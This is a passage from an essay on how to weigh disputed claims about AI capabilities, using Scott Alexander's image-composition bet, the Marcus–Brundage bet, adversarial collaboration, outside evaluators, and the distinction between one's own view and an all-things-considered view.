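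The psychologist Steven Pinker has also supported his doubts with examples, and the blogger Scott Alexander recalls two of them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022, Marcus had noticed that language models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more, and Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't become smarter in the way Alexander expected. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum. In 2023, Pinker noted that a model couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose which statements to quote, and the failed examples don't refute Pinker's wider argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But they are a good reason to ask for a new example, tried on a new model, before believing his next claim that AI can't do something.

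A denier can also set the test in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* gives easier and harder versions of several tests for AI. In one of the harder ones, an AI must turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play that the writer considers as good as a particular admired game. The writer later asked two AI models whether anyone had met this test, and both answered that nobody had. A test that depends on one person's taste is hard for anyone else to settle, but it is still better than a claim that AI will never make a good game.

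Some sceptics reply that the burden of proof lies entirely with people making extraordinary claims. deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says he will consider evidence of what AI does now, but not predictions: "Show, don't tell, prove, don't predict." That is a reasonable demand of enthusiasts, but someone who says enormous change is very unlikely is also making a prediction, and showing what AI does today can't prove it. deBoer appears to accept this, since his essay offers Alexander a bet on the next three years.

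### Bets

A bet forces both sides to say beforehand what would count as being wrong. Alexander had made one in June 2022, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was new. DALL-E 2 usually included the things a prompt mentioned but combined them wrongly. For example, it might put the lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Alexander thought slightly better models would fix this, while a reader called Vitor thought that truly fixing it would be about as hard as building general intelligence.

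Alexander and an opponent bet $100 on five image prompts. One asked for a picture, in the style of stained glass, of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if the best model available on 1 June 2025 got at least three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

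That September, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. His readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked his professional raters to judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat, and Alexander agreed to wait.

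In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recounts what happened next. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post from around the end of 2024, gives a score for one of the later models.

| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
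| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 of 5 | Forum user |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Gwern agreed in June 2025 that Alexander had won. Alexander's premature claim misjudged what Imagen could do in 2022 because he graded his own side's pictures generously. But his forecast for 2025 was right, and someone who stopped listening to him after the raters' verdict would have been wrong to dismiss it.

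Forecasters were also too confident. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen that year, and none did. They had to predict both how well the models would draw and how strictly Chen would judge them. Chen's own company expected Alexander to win by 2025, which makes its rulings against Alexander more credible.

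The bet's terms were also more generous than they sound. A model that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that usually failed could therefore have met the terms, although GPT-4o drew all five scenes on its first try.

Even a clear result didn't end the argument. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming he had won the bet, but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt, which asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Surge AI had asked in 2024 how well the bet measured image understanding. The bet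 did settle whether a model could draw five fairly simple scenes by a certain date.

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a much broader bet of his own against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

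At those odds, Brundage would ordinarily need to be about 91% confident for the bet to be worth making. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The stakes are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet. Marcus also warned readers not to treat the odds as evidence of his beliefs.

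Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. One reason may be that, even if AI manages every other task, Brundage can't win unless it also writes Pulitzer-calibre books, writes Oscar-calibre screenplays or makes Nobel-calibre discoveries. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that, by his count, no system had solved more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, and possibly none had solved any.

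The bet is still open in December 2026. The tenth task, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much easier now that AI has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But the clarified terms require success on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would succeed on all 20 only 36% of the time.

The discovery task will be harder to judge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have found it without Alpöge's extensive guidance. If the judges agree with him, the proof will fail the requirement of little or no human involvement, however important they think it is. A claimant's record of human help can settle this sort of dispute, or at least narrow it.

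### Adversarial collaboration and outside judges

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each possible result would mean. Kahneman and Klein worked in this spirit to find where expert intuition can be trusted. Designing a test together can remove faults that neither side would have found alone. If Shojaee and colleagues had designed their puzzles with a critic such as Lawsen, they would probably have dropped the impossible river crossings before publishing.

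Ernest Davis originally framed the task of formalising proofs in the Marcus and Brundage bet. After Daniel Litt raised concerns and the two discussed them, the terms were limited to proofs whose background is already in libraries of formal mathematics or needs only a little extra reading. Without that limit, a system could have failed on a paper because nobody had yet formalised the earlier theorems it cited, which would be weak evidence of how well the system handles the paper itself.

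The method is slow, and AI companies may replace a model before its supporters and critics agree on a test. It also requires both sides to risk an unwelcome result. Even then, they may not change their minds, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed, and the loser can always say that the test measured something narrower than the real question. People will therefore find it easier to agree on a test of whether a model can handle indemnity clauses than on a test of whether it understands law.

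An outside judge can act faster and doesn't need the two sides to cooperate. Surge AI's raters were able to correct Alexander within weeks because he had published his pictures. But outside judges also have to interpret the rules. Alexander and the forum user, for example, scored Imagen 3 differently. If two judges rate the same outputs separately, their disagreements show how much of a score depends on the judge.

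For unreleased models, outside evaluation also depends on permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #188* reported in October 2026 that the White House was cutting off the UK AI Security Institute's access, and *AI #190* listed the institute as having regained it later that month. A government can therefore interrupt independent testing for reasons unconnected with the models. *AI #188* also says that an accord signed at the White House called on AI companies to arrange for embedded evaluators to work inside the companies. These evaluators would see more than visiting ones but depend more on the company's goodwill. Readers of any outside evaluation should check who chose the tasks, which version the evaluators tested, and whether they were free to publish a bad result.

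### One's own view and the view to act on

The lawyer now has two honest answers for a colleague who asks about the system. She would say 98% based on her trials alone, and 91% after allowing for the computer scientist's denial. Some writers on forecasting recommend keeping such figures separate. They call the first her own view, or inside view, and the second her all-things-considered view, and they suggest arguing from the first and acting on the second.

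The main reason for sharing one's own view is that it prevents people from counting the same opinion twice. Suppose the colleague starts at even odds, hears the computer scientist's denial directly, and then hears the lawyer say 91%. The lawyer's figure already includes the denial, so if he treats the two as separate evidence, he will count the denial twice and end at 71%. If she instead tells him her own figure, 98%, he will correctly reach 91%. In a large group where everyone reports a figure already adjusted towards everyone else's, one influential opinion can be counted many times.

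The objection is that this hides uncertainty. A colleague who hears 98% may assume the lawyer would risk a client's money at those odds, and may repeat the figure without mentioning the computer scientist. Speakers can also misuse the distinction by making bold public statements and then saying, when they turn out to be wrong, that they never meant anyone to act on them.

The objection is a strong argument against giving only one's own view, but the lawyer can avoid it by giving both figures and explaining why they differ. This takes one extra sentence and tells her colleague how much she trusts the computer scientist, which he may want to question.

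She needs the all-things-considered view when she makes decisions, because she can't suspend judgement about what to do. The encyclopedia describes a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. The doctor may have no opinion about which is better, but the patient needs treatment, and waiting amounts to choosing against surgery for now. Similarly, a law firm that puts off a decision about an AI system has decided to do without it in the meantime.

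Huemer warned outsiders against trusting their own answers where experts disagree. The lawyer's trials still deserve weight, because she ran them on the system in question and counted the results. But she has no trials that show whether such systems will replace lawyers within ten years, and if the experts are divided about that, she should be unsure too.

Someone who has read about AI for years usually can't say how much of her impression of a new model comes from using it and how much comes from her reading. But she can record what she tried and what happened, and write down her own estimate of what the model can do before she looks up anyone else's.
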